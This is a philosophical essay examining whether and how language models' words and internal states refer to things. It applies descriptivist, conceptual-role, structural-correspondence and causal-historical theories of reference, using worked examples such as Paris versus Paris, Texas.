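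Different speakers can associate different descriptions with the same name. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person thinks of David Cameron as the prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, while his wife Samantha thinks of him as "my husband", or as "my ex-husband" if they divorce. All of these fit the same man, but the theory doesn't guarantee that different people's descriptions will. Each use of a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker has in mind at the time, so two uses refer to the same thing only by coincidence.

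A single description also can't turn out to be wrong about the name's bearer. If "Aristotle" just meant "the teacher of Alexander the Great", historians could never discover that Aristotle hadn't taught Alexander. In 1958 John Searle proposed that a name is connected with its bearer's characteristics only "in a loose sort of way" (quoted in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity*, 2012). On this *cluster theory*, a name is associated with many descriptions and refers to whatever fits enough of them. In Saul Kripke's restatement, which Sider sets out, some descriptions can count for more than others. The name refers to the one thing that fits most of them by weight, and if no single thing does, the name doesn't refer.

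If $w_i$ is the weight of description $i$, and $s_i(y)$ is 1 when the candidate $y$ fits that description and 0 when it doesn't, the candidate's score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(y).$$

A hypothetical boy in Dallas has an aunt who lives in Paris, Texas. He has also heard of the French city but hasn't realised that there are two places, so he has one cluster of five descriptions for "Paris". The weights on the descriptions are invented.

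| Description | What fits it | Weight in May | Weight in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the capital of France | French city | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| The Louvre is there | French city | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The Seine runs through it | French city | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| My aunt lives there | Texan town | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| It is a drive away from Dallas | Texan town | 0.15 | 0.30 |

In May the French city scores 0.60 and the Texan town 0.40, so the boy's "Paris" refers to the city in France. He then spends the summer with his aunt, and by September the scores are 0.30 and 0.70. His "Paris" now refers to the Texan town, although he still believes the same five things and neither place has changed. If the weights changed steadily, the places tied at 0.50 a third of the way through the summer, and at that moment his word referred to nothing. An unweighted count would have favored the French city, three to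 two, in both months.

### A model's associations as descriptions

In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) applies Frege's and Russell's theories to language models but grants that other theories might better match how the models work. A model's closest equivalent to the boy's descriptions is the set of associations around an internal concept, meaning the continuations that the concept makes more probable. For instance, when Yona and colleagues activated the neuron for a particular person, the model could often name that person's spouse. An association's weight could then be the drop in the matching continuation's probability when researchers remove the concept's internal state.

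Training sets these weights by comparing continuations with one another. Rhee gives the formula for how the training loss $L$ changes with the score $z_v$ that the model assigns to a token $v$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}_{v=y}.$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability the model gave to $v$, and the last term is 1 for the token $y$ that came next and 0 for every other token. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to this derivative. Suppose each word is one token and a text reads "In Paris we queued for the Louvre". Just before the last word, the model gave "Louvre" a probability of 0.5 and "rodeo" 0.1. The derivative is −0.5 for "Louvre" and 0.1 for "rodeo", so training raises the first score and lowers the second. Over many sentences, adjustments like these make some associations with Paris much stronger than others.

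A model's associations differ from Searle's clusters in two ways. First, his clusters consist of what speakers regard as essential and established facts about a name's bearer, whereas a model's associations are strong if they help predict text. A model may link Paris more strongly with fashion than with its latitude, although the latitude does far more to identify the city. Second, an association isn't a description. A link between "Paris" and "Louvre" doesn't specify whether the museum is in the city, near it or named after it, so the link has no definite content for a place to fit or fail to fit.

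Still, models do connect descriptions with names. *Before the Word* tested three small models on 200 nouns for concrete objects. Each model read a description that didn't contain the name, followed by "This object is called". The experiment compared the activation at "called" with the activations the model produces after the actual name and after ten other names of similar familiarity and length. The score was 1 if the right name was the closest match, 1/2 if it was the second closest, and so on, so guessing would average

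$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{11}\right) \approx 0.27.$$

The state after the description predicted the name better than chance in all three models, but a second method of reading the name from that state stayed near chance. Copying the activations over the whole description into a prompt with an empty description also made the right name more probable, though this is close to copying the description itself. Copying only the activation at "called", from halfway up the layers, had a weak effect.

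All of these descriptions were true of the objects named. That limits what the results can show about reference, because rival accounts differ about the referent only when descriptions are missing or false.

### Ignorance, error and the man called Schmidt

Kripke argued that people can refer to something even when their description of it fits many things or fits the wrong one. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others. Even "a physicist named Feynman" doesn't single him out if two physicists have that name. Yet someone who overhears the name and asks "Who is Feynman?" is referring to Richard Feynman.

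Speakers' mistakes cause a different problem for the descriptive account. Raatikainen gives the example of a speaker whose only substantial description of Columbus is "the first European in America". Some unknown Viking best fits that description, but the speaker surely has a false belief about Columbus rather than a true one about the Viking.

Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know him only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In Kripke's best-known case, which is fictional, a man named Schmidt actually did the work, Gödel got hold of the manuscript, and everyone has credited Gödel ever since. Schmidt fits the description, so on the descriptive account people who say "Gödel" have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they were plainly talking about Gödel. Using a cluster of descriptions doesn't help if the famous deed dominates it. If a speaker gives "proved incompleteness"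 a weight of 0.7 and "worked in Princeton" 0.3, Schmidt still fits better than Gödel, by 0.7 to 0.3.

Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, reports that Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argue that speakers in Hong Kong don't share Kripke's judgement and think "Gödel" in the story refers to Schmidt. If they are right, the case can't settle the matter by itself. But as Stanley notes, it is only one of Kripke's many empirical arguments, and the examples of Feynman and Columbus don't depend on it.

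The argument from error affects what counts as a mistake by a model. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, imagine a model writing a biography of Peano that mixes true and false claims. We can only call the false claims false if "Peano" in the output refers to Peano. But if the model has read little about him and most of its associations are wrong, then on the descriptive account its state for Peano might fit nobody, or fit someone else better, and the biography would not be about Peano. That seems wrong, because people say a model has made something up about a person precisely when its claims don't fit that person.

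Defenders of descriptions have two main replies. The first, from Peter Strawson, is that speakers can borrow descriptions from experts, so that "Feynman" refers to whoever best fits what physicists know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this handles the Feynman case but leaves ordinary speakers without any special authority over whom they mean. It also doesn't solve the Schmidt case, because in Kripke's story the experts are wrong too.

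David Lewis, Fred Kroon and Frank Jackson have a more ingenious reply, called *causal descriptivism*. Even a speaker who knows almost nothing about Gödel can think of him as "the person my source calls 'Gödel'". This description fits Gödel and not Schmidt, because the speaker's source, and the source's source, were passing on a name that people originally gave to Gödel. The causal descriptivist can include in the description whatever chain of uses Kripke thinks settles the referent.

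Raatikainen endorses two objections from Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny. The first is that the full description would have to state the correct theory of reference, which hardly any speakers know. The second is that if a chain does connect the name to its bearer, the chain is enough to explain the reference, and the description is unnecessary. Raatikainen also objects that the simpler description "the thing to which 'N' refers" presupposes the reference it was meant to explain.

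For a model, the first objection is partly an empirical question. A causal descriptivist could say that speakers know the theory only implicitly, and that their reactions to stories like Kripke's show this. Researchers could look for something similar in a model, such as an internal state that tracks where the model got a name and affects how the model uses it. If there is no such state, "the person my source calls 'Gödel'" isn't among the model's associations and can't fix the referent. Even if there is one, the second objection still applies.

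### Meaning from a whole web of concepts

Kripke's examples all concern names with a few descriptions attached. Some theorists look instead at a concept's *conceptual role*, the way it relates to a whole web of other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend the best-known version of this approach in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, where they argue that a concept gets its meaning from this role.

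They use the example of a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see and stamps larger than a house, so no physical feature seems essential. Very roughly, these are all stamps because people pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. The concept of a stamp therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery, and changes when one of them does. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

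Piantadosi and Hill were answering a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages passing through. It becomes expert in using the word "coconut" but couldn't pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that text alone can't teach meaning. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks the part of the concept's role that involves how coconuts look. But they argue that it has other parts, just as people had a meaningful concept of water before they knew its chemical composition. They treat reference as an optional aspect of a conceptual role, relevant to only some concepts.

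The view is still taken seriously. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as one of three main replies to people who doubt that a model's words mean anything. But it is mainly a theory of meaning, and such a theory need not settle what words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill also hold that the right relationships between concepts allow one to determine the referent. On that point their view resembles the descriptive account and faces some of the same objections.

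Rhee's *referential profiles* are closer to Searle's clusters. A profile is a structured set of descriptions, memories, lines of inference, emotional associations, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes that lets a word or a conversation converge on one thing. No speaker uses a whole profile at once. "Paris" in a geography lesson brings up the capital of France, "Paris" in a conversation about art brings up museums, and "Paris, Texas" brings up a different profile. Rhee argues that a language model can continue a text well only if the context activates the right profile, and that some false answers come from activating the wrong one.

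Rhee can explain stability better because a profile includes abilities as well as information. One person may associate Paris with the Eiffel Tower and another with a childhood trip, but if one of them says that Paris is the capital of Germany, the other can correct the mistake and the first can accept the correction. Reference stays stable because such corrections keep bringing people's profiles closer together, even though their associations still differ.

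However, correction can't establish what a name refers to. The claim about Germany is a mistake about Paris only if "Paris" already refers to the French city. Otherwise, one could equally say that the speaker was using the name for Berlin. Rhee allows for this, since he accepts that a model's reference derives from human uses of words that already connect to the world. His profiles help explain how a model selects and keeps a referent, but they don't supply it.

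### Can a pattern pick out its objects?

A third related account replaces descriptions with geometry. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) examines the idea that internal states represent things through a *structural correspondence*, in which each state can be paired with a thing so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For example, some cells in a rat's brain are active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of activity works like a map.

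Language models have patterns of this kind too. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues in which words for similar colours produced similar activations, so the arrangement of the activations partly matched that of the colours. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which activations for events lay roughly in chronological order, and other directions that tracked where places are.

The *permutation objection* shows that even a detailed pattern in a model's states for places can match something other than those places, so the match alone doesn't establish that the states are about them. For example, a model might use four internal states, $p$, $f$, $w$ and $q$, for Paris, France, Warsaw and Poland. One kind of link runs from $p$ to $f$ and from $w$ to $q$, and seems to stand for "is the capital of".

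1. There are $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways of pairing the four states with the four places.
2. If the link does stand for "is the capital of", only two pairings respect it. One is the intended pairing. The other swaps the two countries along with their capitals, so that $p$ goes with Warsaw and $f$ with Poland.
3. A second kind of link, from $f$ to $q$, can stand for "is west of". France is west of Poland, so only the intended pairing remains. It now looks as if enough relations would always settle the matter.
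4. But we have assumed that we know what the links stand for, and the pattern doesn't include that information. Pair the states with four spoons in a drawer, in any order. Define a relation between spoons that holds exactly when the first kind of link holds between the matching states, and another for the second kind. The spoons now have the same pattern of relations as the states.
5. The same method works for any four objects, and for any number of states and links.

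In symbols, if $h$ pairs each state with an object and $R$ is a relation among states, we can define a relation $R^*$ among the objects by

$$R^*(x,y) \text{ holds exactly when } R(h^{-1}(x),\, h^{-1}(y)) \text{ holds.}$$

The pairing $h$ then preserves the pattern by definition, so the pattern alone is compatible with every one-to-one pairing with any collection of the right size. Max Newman raised this kind of problem for Russell in 1928, and Hilary Putnam later made a version of it famous.

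The artificial relation between the spoons has exactly the same pattern as a real relation, such as being a capital. It may be right that only real relations should count, but the pattern can't rule out the artificial one.

The objection also affects ordinary descriptions. "The capital of France" picks out Paris only if "capital" and "France" already refer to something. If they refer through further descriptions, and those through others, we eventually come back to descriptions that mention Paris. As Sider explains, Kripke required the cluster theory to avoid this kind of circle. A few terms with independently fixed reference might be enough to break it. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which a model needed only a few examples connecting words to real colours to line up the rest of its colour terms. But the examples have to get their reference from something other than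 fit.

### Adding success at a task

Williams agrees that correspondences are too common to determine what a state represents. On the theory he examines, a correspondence matters only if the system exploits it, and he divides exploitation into two conditions.

First, the relation among the states has to affect what the system does. The colours of neurons might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours, so they don't represent anything. Second, the match with things in the world has to help explain why the system succeeds. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

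There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that models answered questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector to an activation. When the researchers added the vector that changed "Poland" into "Warsaw" to the activation for "China", "Beijing" became more likely. Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

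The second condition rules out the spoons in the drawer, because a match between them and the model's states could not explain the model's correct answers about capitals. A more serious possibility, which the condition leaves open, is that the states match the statistics of text about capitals, and match the capitals themselves only because people write about them fairly accurately. The match with text would then explain the model's success, and the states would be about words.

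Williams proposes separating these possibilities by using countries where the two patterns differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real country-capital pairs more closely, separately adjust them to match the common word pairs, and compare which change improves the model's performance more.

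Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test in 2023. They moved the activations for city names away from the positions that a probe associated with the cities' real coordinates, and the models became much worse at identifying which country each city was in. Williams points out that they didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the activations matched word statistics. Chen and colleagues also scored the answers for truth, although these models had only been trained to predict the next token.

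This last criticism matters because success depends on what the task is. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. On Williams's view, the model's task depends on what its training selected for. The reply to the permutation objection is good, but it works by giving up the idea that fit alone determines the referent.

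### When there is no object to reach

If fit isn't enough, one alternative is to look at where a word came from. Mandelkern and Linzen do this, arguing that a model's words can inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. Baggio and Murphy accept a version of that argument for names such as "Peano", but deny that it extends to most other words. "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" also have histories of use, but they argue that those histories lead back to concepts that organise people's knowledge, actions and bodily states, rather than to an object.

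They hold a form of *internalism* in which words are instructions to systems in the speaker's mind, and in which people, not words, refer to things. Two people can understand each other because their individual languages overlap enough, even if they don't share a language that links words to objects.

The history of the word "democracy" leads back to many different city-states and parliaments that people have called democracies. Deciding which of them really were democracies depends on what people think democracy involves, such as voting and the peaceful transfer of power. So an account based on conceptual role has an advantage for words of this kind, though it would be odd to expect one theory to cover every word. Raatikainen, who defends the causal-historical approach, also thinks that different terms work in different ways. "Vixen" and "Jack the Ripper" refer by description, "momentum"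 may get its meaning from a cluster of scientific laws, and chains of use matter most for names and for words for substances, such as "water".

Baggio and Murphy don't think internalism helps language models. They argue that a model lacks the cognitive systems that give human words their content, and that it can't form intentions of its own. They also ask what "here" could refer to in a model's output, given that the model isn't anywhere in the relevant sense. Piantadosi and Hill would reply to the first point that the model's own states can have a conceptual role, though a thinner one than ours. If they are right, a model's concept of democracy can be stable only in the sense that its role stays the same, because there is no single object for it to keep referring to.

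### What kind of stability to expect

For concepts that do have a particular referent, the descriptive account predicts that reference lasts as long as the dominant associations do, and that it changes more easily when their margin is small. In May, the boy's French descriptions outweighed his Texan ones by 0.60 to 0.40, so shifting a little more than 0.10 of the weight from French to Texan would have changed what he was talking about. The same reasoning suggests that a model's state for the French capital should be hard to change, because so much text supports its associations, while its state for the Texan town could change after far less text.

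Retraining could change the referent for everyone. If a developer trained a model further on many documents about Lamar County, Texas, where the smaller Paris is, associations with the courthouse and the local newspaper might outweigh those with the Louvre. On the conceptual-role version, the new documents wouldn't have to mention Paris. Changing what the model associates with France or capital cities could also change its concept of Paris, as a new form of payment changed the concept of a stamp.

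A persuasive conversation is a harder case, because reference could depend either on the associations stored in the model's weights or only on those active in the current context. For Frege and Russell, a speaker refers to whatever fits the description the speaker has in mind at the time, which suggests counting the active associations. A user who insists that Paris is a colony on Mars could then leave the model's concept of Paris without a referent in that conversation, while it still refers to the French city in others. If only the stored associations count, the user can't change the referent.

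The descriptive account also makes it harder to judge updates. Suppose a model used to write that Paris is the capital of France, and the retrained version writes that Paris is a town of about 25,000 people. On the descriptive account, the two versions may not contradict each other, because each may be right about a different place. Raatikainen argues that a theory of reference should let people with very different beliefs contradict each other, instead of merely talking about different things. To say that the new version is wrong about the French city, we need something other than its current associations to connect the new version to that city.

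## The causal-historical account: reference inherited through training text

On the *causal-historical account* of reference, a term refers to whatever its chain of past uses leads back to. The history of the name might therefore still connect a retrained model to the French city, even though the model's associations may no longer do so. Saul Kripke proposed this account for human speakers in 1970 as an alternative to the descriptive account. Philosophers have recently applied it to the words that language models write, but applying it to the states inside a model takes an extra step.

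### Naming something and passing the name on

Kripke's account starts with a naming event, which he called a baptism. Someone names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Parents can name a baby by pointing, and astronomers could name Neptune before they had seen it by describing it as the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus.

Other people learn the name from those who were there and pass it on. Koch's example in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* illustrates how little a person needs to know to join this chain. Martha has lived for years on a remote island without news, and the first thing she hears about Barack Obama is a conspiracy theorist's claim that he was not born in the United States. Martha can now repeat the claim, or ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive. Each time she is talking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

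Kripke thought that someone who hears a name inherits its reference only if they intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and then calls a pet aardvark "Napoleon" is using a name with a causal link to the emperor, but isn't referring to him. Much of the argument about language models concerns this requirement.

### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

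Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words that stand for substances and kinds. On his imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1700, when nobody on either planet knew the composition of the local liquid, an English speaker and her Twin Earth counterpart would have believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet her word would have referred to H₂O and her counterpart's to XYZ, because each community had been using the word for its own local liquid.

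Mandelkern and Linzen think it is obvious that "water" already meant H₂O before chemists worked out its composition, because the chemists discovered something about water rather than giving the word a new meaning.

Putnam's other example concerns people who know nothing that distinguishes elms from beeches. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must still mean beeches when that person says it. This is partly because of the word's history and partly because of *deference*, which is using a word to mean whatever other speakers or experts mean by it. A few people who know about trees can therefore keep the word's reference stable for everyone else.

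### How "Madagascar" moved

Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that a name's referent can change even when everyone in the chain means to preserve it. "Madagascar" comes from a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as the sailors did, and later Europeans meant to use it as he did. The name now refers to the island, although on Kripke's simple picture this unbroken chain should have kept it referring to part of the mainland.

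Evans proposed that a name refers to the *dominant causal source* of the information that speakers associate with it. Suppose that in 1300, eight of every ten things Europeans associated with "Madagascar" came from the mainland, through sailors' reports. By 1700, after many voyages to the island, nine of every ten came from the island. At some point between those dates, the name came to refer to the island, without anyone deciding to change it. Unlike the descriptive account, this one depends on where the information came from, and the information needn't be true. A sailor's tale of a giant bird on the island counts towards the island even if no such bird ever lived there.

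Kripke answered that speakers' settled intention to talk about the island came to override their intention to follow earlier usage. On both answers, a name's referent can change when the practice of using it changes. For Evans, a gradual change in the sources of people's information is enough.

### The ants, Luke and a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models by comparing two ways of producing the same sentence. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to leave a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, the student whose only information about Peano is that false sentence, texts you the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything.

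Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because he knows almost nothing about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen note that even his belief that people in Peano's day called him "Peano" could be false. If Peano's contemporaries all called him something else and "Peano" were a later invention, Luke would still be referring to him. The difference, they argue, is that Luke got the word from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano, and the ants didn't.

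A language model might learn from the same sentence and later write it. A common argument that its "Peano" doesn't refer is that the model has only received strings of symbols, and a symbol's form doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings came from people who were using them to refer. Luke can't inspect the word's history either, and he doesn't need to in order to refer to Peano.

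They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. Most people would probably accept that he refers to Peano. If so, being cut off from the world except through text doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a person with wishes and intentions, so his case can't show that a system without them could also refer.

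Whether a language model belongs to the community whose practice it learned from depends on what membership requires. If it requires drawing the right inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", models should do well, since they learn connections between words. If it requires an intention to use words as the community does, Mandelkern and Linzen leave the answer open. They say only that we shouldn't hold models to a higher standard than small children, who refer to things without a clear idea of a speech community.

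### Does the model need an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the intentions that literal meaning requires, and conclude that their outputs are meaningless. They also reject the suggestion that deference could replace these intentions. Deferring to botanists about "beech" seems to consist of intending to mean what they mean by it, so deference would require the same kind of intention.

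Koch grants for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, but argues that their words refer anyway. He first distinguishes learning a name from using it later. A person learning a name has to tie their later uses to the use they learned from, and they do this by forming an intention. After that, people mostly say the name automatically, and it keeps the same referent unless they form a conflicting intention, such as the intention to give the name to an aardvark.

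A model without intentions can't form a conflicting intention, so on this view the only difficulty is at the learning stage. Koch argues that at this stage the model's design does what an intention does in a person. Kripke's requirement was meant to ensure continuity between past and future use. Training ensures this too, because it adjusts the model until it uses words as they are used in the training text. Koch accepts that a system built to use words in some deviant way would not inherit reference, but language models happen not to be built that way.

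He extends the argument from names to words for natural kinds, such as "gold", and social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard". People can introduce these words with samples and pass them on much as they do names.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green questions both parts of Koch's argument. First, suppose a speaker who has been saying "Barack Obama" tells us that she didn't intend to refer to anyone. She has no conflicting intention either, so she meets Koch's condition for later uses. Yet her admission would make us doubt that she was referring to Obama. Second, Green doubts that models apply words "in just the same way" as people do. Models compute with long lists of numbers, and a model that learned from someone's description of a red beach ball can't look at the ball.

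Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim concerns what models are built to do and holds even if they do it by quite different means. A person who can't see the beach ball can still refer to people by name. This seems right, and it answers the beach ball example. Green's example of the speaker with no intentions is harder to dismiss, although it may show only that we expect people to have such intentions.

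Another weakness of the design argument is that developers train chatbots further after teaching them to predict text. This later training teaches them to give helpful answers and follow instructions, which can include instructions to use a familiar name for something new. Koch treats the first stage of training as the essential one, but the finished product isn't built solely to continue existing usage.

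The argument also applies to very simple systems. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word from a table of common word pairs is built to continue existing usage too, so if design is enough for reference, its "Peano" refers to Peano. Koch could accept this result, since a photocopied name also refers. But then the argument doesn't depend on the system having anything like an internal concept of Peano.

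Wheeler looks for the missing intentions in a model's designers. On this view, the designers' intentions give the model's words *derivative reference*. No designer has heard of everyone mentioned in the training text, but the designers could have a general intention that the model use names as people do. Martha needs only a general intention of this kind to refer to Obama.

The two views give different results in unusual cases. Suppose an engineer trains a next-word predictor on Italian newspapers that she believes are random test data. On Koch's view, the program's "Parigi" refers to Paris, because the program is built to continue the newspapers' use of words. On the derivative view, it apparently doesn't, because nobody intended the program to use Italian words. I find it hard to say which answer is better.

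### Meaning from the language itself

Another way to do without the model's intentions is to say, as Pepp does, that meaning can come from the language used rather than from an intention behind each use. "Paris" is an English word with an established use, and a model that produces English produces that word. But it is hard to say what makes a string of letters an English word. The ants' pattern has the right shape but isn't a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only speakers' attitudes can make a string of letters a word.

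Green bases his answer on J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, the act of uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "The dog is barking". If what he says is sensitive to the fact that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb, he has performed a phatic act, and "mbwa" refers to dogs. If dust happens to settle in the shape of the same sentence, there are no words on the floor, because grammar had no influence on where the dust fell. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. His argument covers words such as "every" and "might", which nobody could introduce by pointing at a sample.

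Koch objects that phatic acts also require intentions. A speaker whose cough happens to sound just like "go" hasn't uttered the word, because she didn't intend to produce a word of English. This objection isn't very strong coming from Koch, however. If a model's design can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, it is unclear why it can't also replace the intention to speak English.

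Koch's other objection is more serious. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and someone happens to have it. Koch is a competent speaker of English, but he hasn't referred to that person. His grammatical competence would be the same whoever the name belonged to, so it can't connect the name to a particular person. If Green answers that the connection comes from the name's established use in a language, Green still has to explain what connects that use to the name's bearer. Kripke's chain is an answer to that question.

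Green also considers names shared by more than one person. Training text uses "Aristotle" for both the ancient philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, so two causal chains reach the model through the same name. A mention of the doctrine of the four causes in the output suggests the name refers to the philosopher, while a mention of Jackie Onassis suggests the magnate. Where nothing in the output favours either man, Green thinks there may be no fact about which one the name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly concede that if a model belongs to the many communities that wrote its training text, the reference of its words may often be indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people, to a lesser degree.

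### Water or oxygen?

The arguments so far depend on a word's history leading back to one thing, but Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that it often doesn't. Explanations are usually contrastive, meaning they account for why one thing is true rather than a particular alternative. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because our rivers contained H₂O and no XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every water molecule contains an oxygen atom, so oxygen was present wherever people found H₂O.

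Adding detail to the history does little to settle whether "water" refers to H₂O or to oxygen. Any chain of uses that leads back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen, and so does any naming event at which someone pointed at a lake. Deference to chemists doesn't settle it by itself, because chemists use the word in more than one way. They use "water" for pure samples of H₂O and not for pure samples of oxygen, but they also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure. Even at work, a chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept a substance that would be useless in a study sensitive to isotopes. Ostertag concludes that ordinary speakers would have to defer to just the right class of uses, and that we can't explain how they do so without appealing to beliefs or abilities as well as history.

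A similar problem arises for "Paris". When people use the name for the French city, they are also in causal contact with the river bank it stands on, the local government and a much larger urban area. About two million people live inside the city limits and more than ten million in the wider area, so a model's answer about the population of Paris could be right on one reading and badly wrong on another.

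The objection shows that history in this thin sense isn't enough to fix what any word refers to, whether a person or a machine produces it. It doesn't show that models can't inherit reference. Human speakers could settle that "water" refers to the liquid and not to one of its components, and a model could inherit that result without being able to settle the matter itself. But what such inheritance requires is again a question about intentions. Ostertag accepts that there would be no barrier in principle if models could have intentions to refer, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that models have such intentions.

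### A theory less tied to human speakers

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think these disputes arise partly because philosophers developed their theories by studying only humans. Baptisms and intentions to follow other speakers may be the human way of doing something more general. They therefore propose to start from the human case and drop the requirements specific to humans, stopping before the theory becomes too vague to be useful.

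Cappelen and Dever imagine a program called SmartCredit, which decides whether a loan applicant is high risk. Its developers trained it on thousands of cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and adjusted it until its answers matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training serves the same function as a baptism, or naming event, and connects the program's output to the property of being high risk, even though the program never pointed at anything or intended to follow anyone's usage.

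Suppose the person who labelled the cases mistakenly marked three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. If the output stands for the property the labelled cases share, it stands for being either high risk or one of A, B and C. If it stands for the property the labeller had in mind, it stands for being high risk, and the three labels are mistakes.

The scoring rule can matter too. Suppose the program gives a probability of $p$ that an applicant is high risk, and the correct label is "high risk". Two common penalties for the error are

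$$\text{Brier} = 2(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{log-loss} = -\log_{10} p.$$

If $p$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises from 1.960 to 1.996, or by less than 2 per cent, while the log-loss penalty rises from 2 to 3. Training with log-loss therefore puts more pressure on the program to avoid confident mistakes. Cappelen and Dever imagine that people who speculate in bitcoin are especially hard for the program to classify. In that case, the output might stand for "high risk" on one version of the theory and "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" on another, equally reasonable version.

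To choose between such versions, they recommend the one on which people who use the program gain the most knowledge from it. Which version that is can depend on how many applicants are bitcoin speculators and on whether the bank lends to them. The same program, with identical weights, might therefore stand for one property at one bank and a different property at another. Someone who thinks that reference shouldn't depend so closely on users' interests has a reason to reject the recommendation.

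The approach also fits language models less well than SmartCredit. In a model's initial training, the right answer is the next token in the text, and nobody labels each sentence with the things it is about. Training therefore connects the model directly to what people write, and any connection to Paris has to depend on the writers' references to the city.

### From output words to internal states

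None of these arguments yet shows that anything inside a model refers to Paris. Cappelen and Dever postpone discussing internal states that don't appear in the output. They compare looking for reference in a program's computations to looking for the value of a dollar bill in its threads. The bill's value depends on how people use it, but we still have to be able to say which objects are dollar bills, and it is difficult to say which parts of a model are its internal concepts.

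Koch's appeal to design doesn't extend easily to a model's internal states. Training scores a model on the words it predicts, and the score is the same whichever internal states lead to those words. All the numbers inside a model can change without changing any output, as in the earlier example of a rotated network. So if design ensures continuity of use, it does so for words rather than for internal states. Designers may intend a model to use "Paris" as English speakers do, but they have no intentions about a particular direction in activation space.

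So the argument needs a *bridging principle*, a rule for deriving what an internal state refers to from what words refer to. The simplest such rule is that a state refers to whatever the words that activate it refer to. Under this rule, a state can never be active by mistake. If the model mistakes Paris, Texas for Paris, France, and its state for the French city is active on a sentence about the Texan one, the rule implies that the state then refers to the Texan one. The rule also fits poorly with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was active on pictures as well as words, and weakly active on other bridges.

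A state need not refer to the same thing as the words it leads the model to write. Turning on a neuron that Yona and colleagues found for a person could lead the model to name that person's spouse, so if the output determined reference, the neuron for Barack Obama would refer to Michelle Obama.

A better candidate adapts Evans's idea of a dominant source. Let $M$ be all the mentions in the training text, and let $M_x$ be the mentions in which the writer was referring to the thing $x$. Let $c(m,s)$ be how much the mention $m$ contributed to forming the state $s$. Then the share of the state's formation that comes from references to $x$ is

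$$\text{share}(s,x) = \frac{\sum_{m \in M_x} c(m,s)}{\sum_{m \in M} c(m,s)}.$$

The principle would be that a state refers to $x$ if $x$ has by far the largest share and the model uses the state to process text about $x$. Suppose 90,000 mentions of the French city and 10,000 mentions of the Texan town contributed equally to one state. The shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the state refers to the French city, and the model makes a mistake when the state is active on text about the Texan town.

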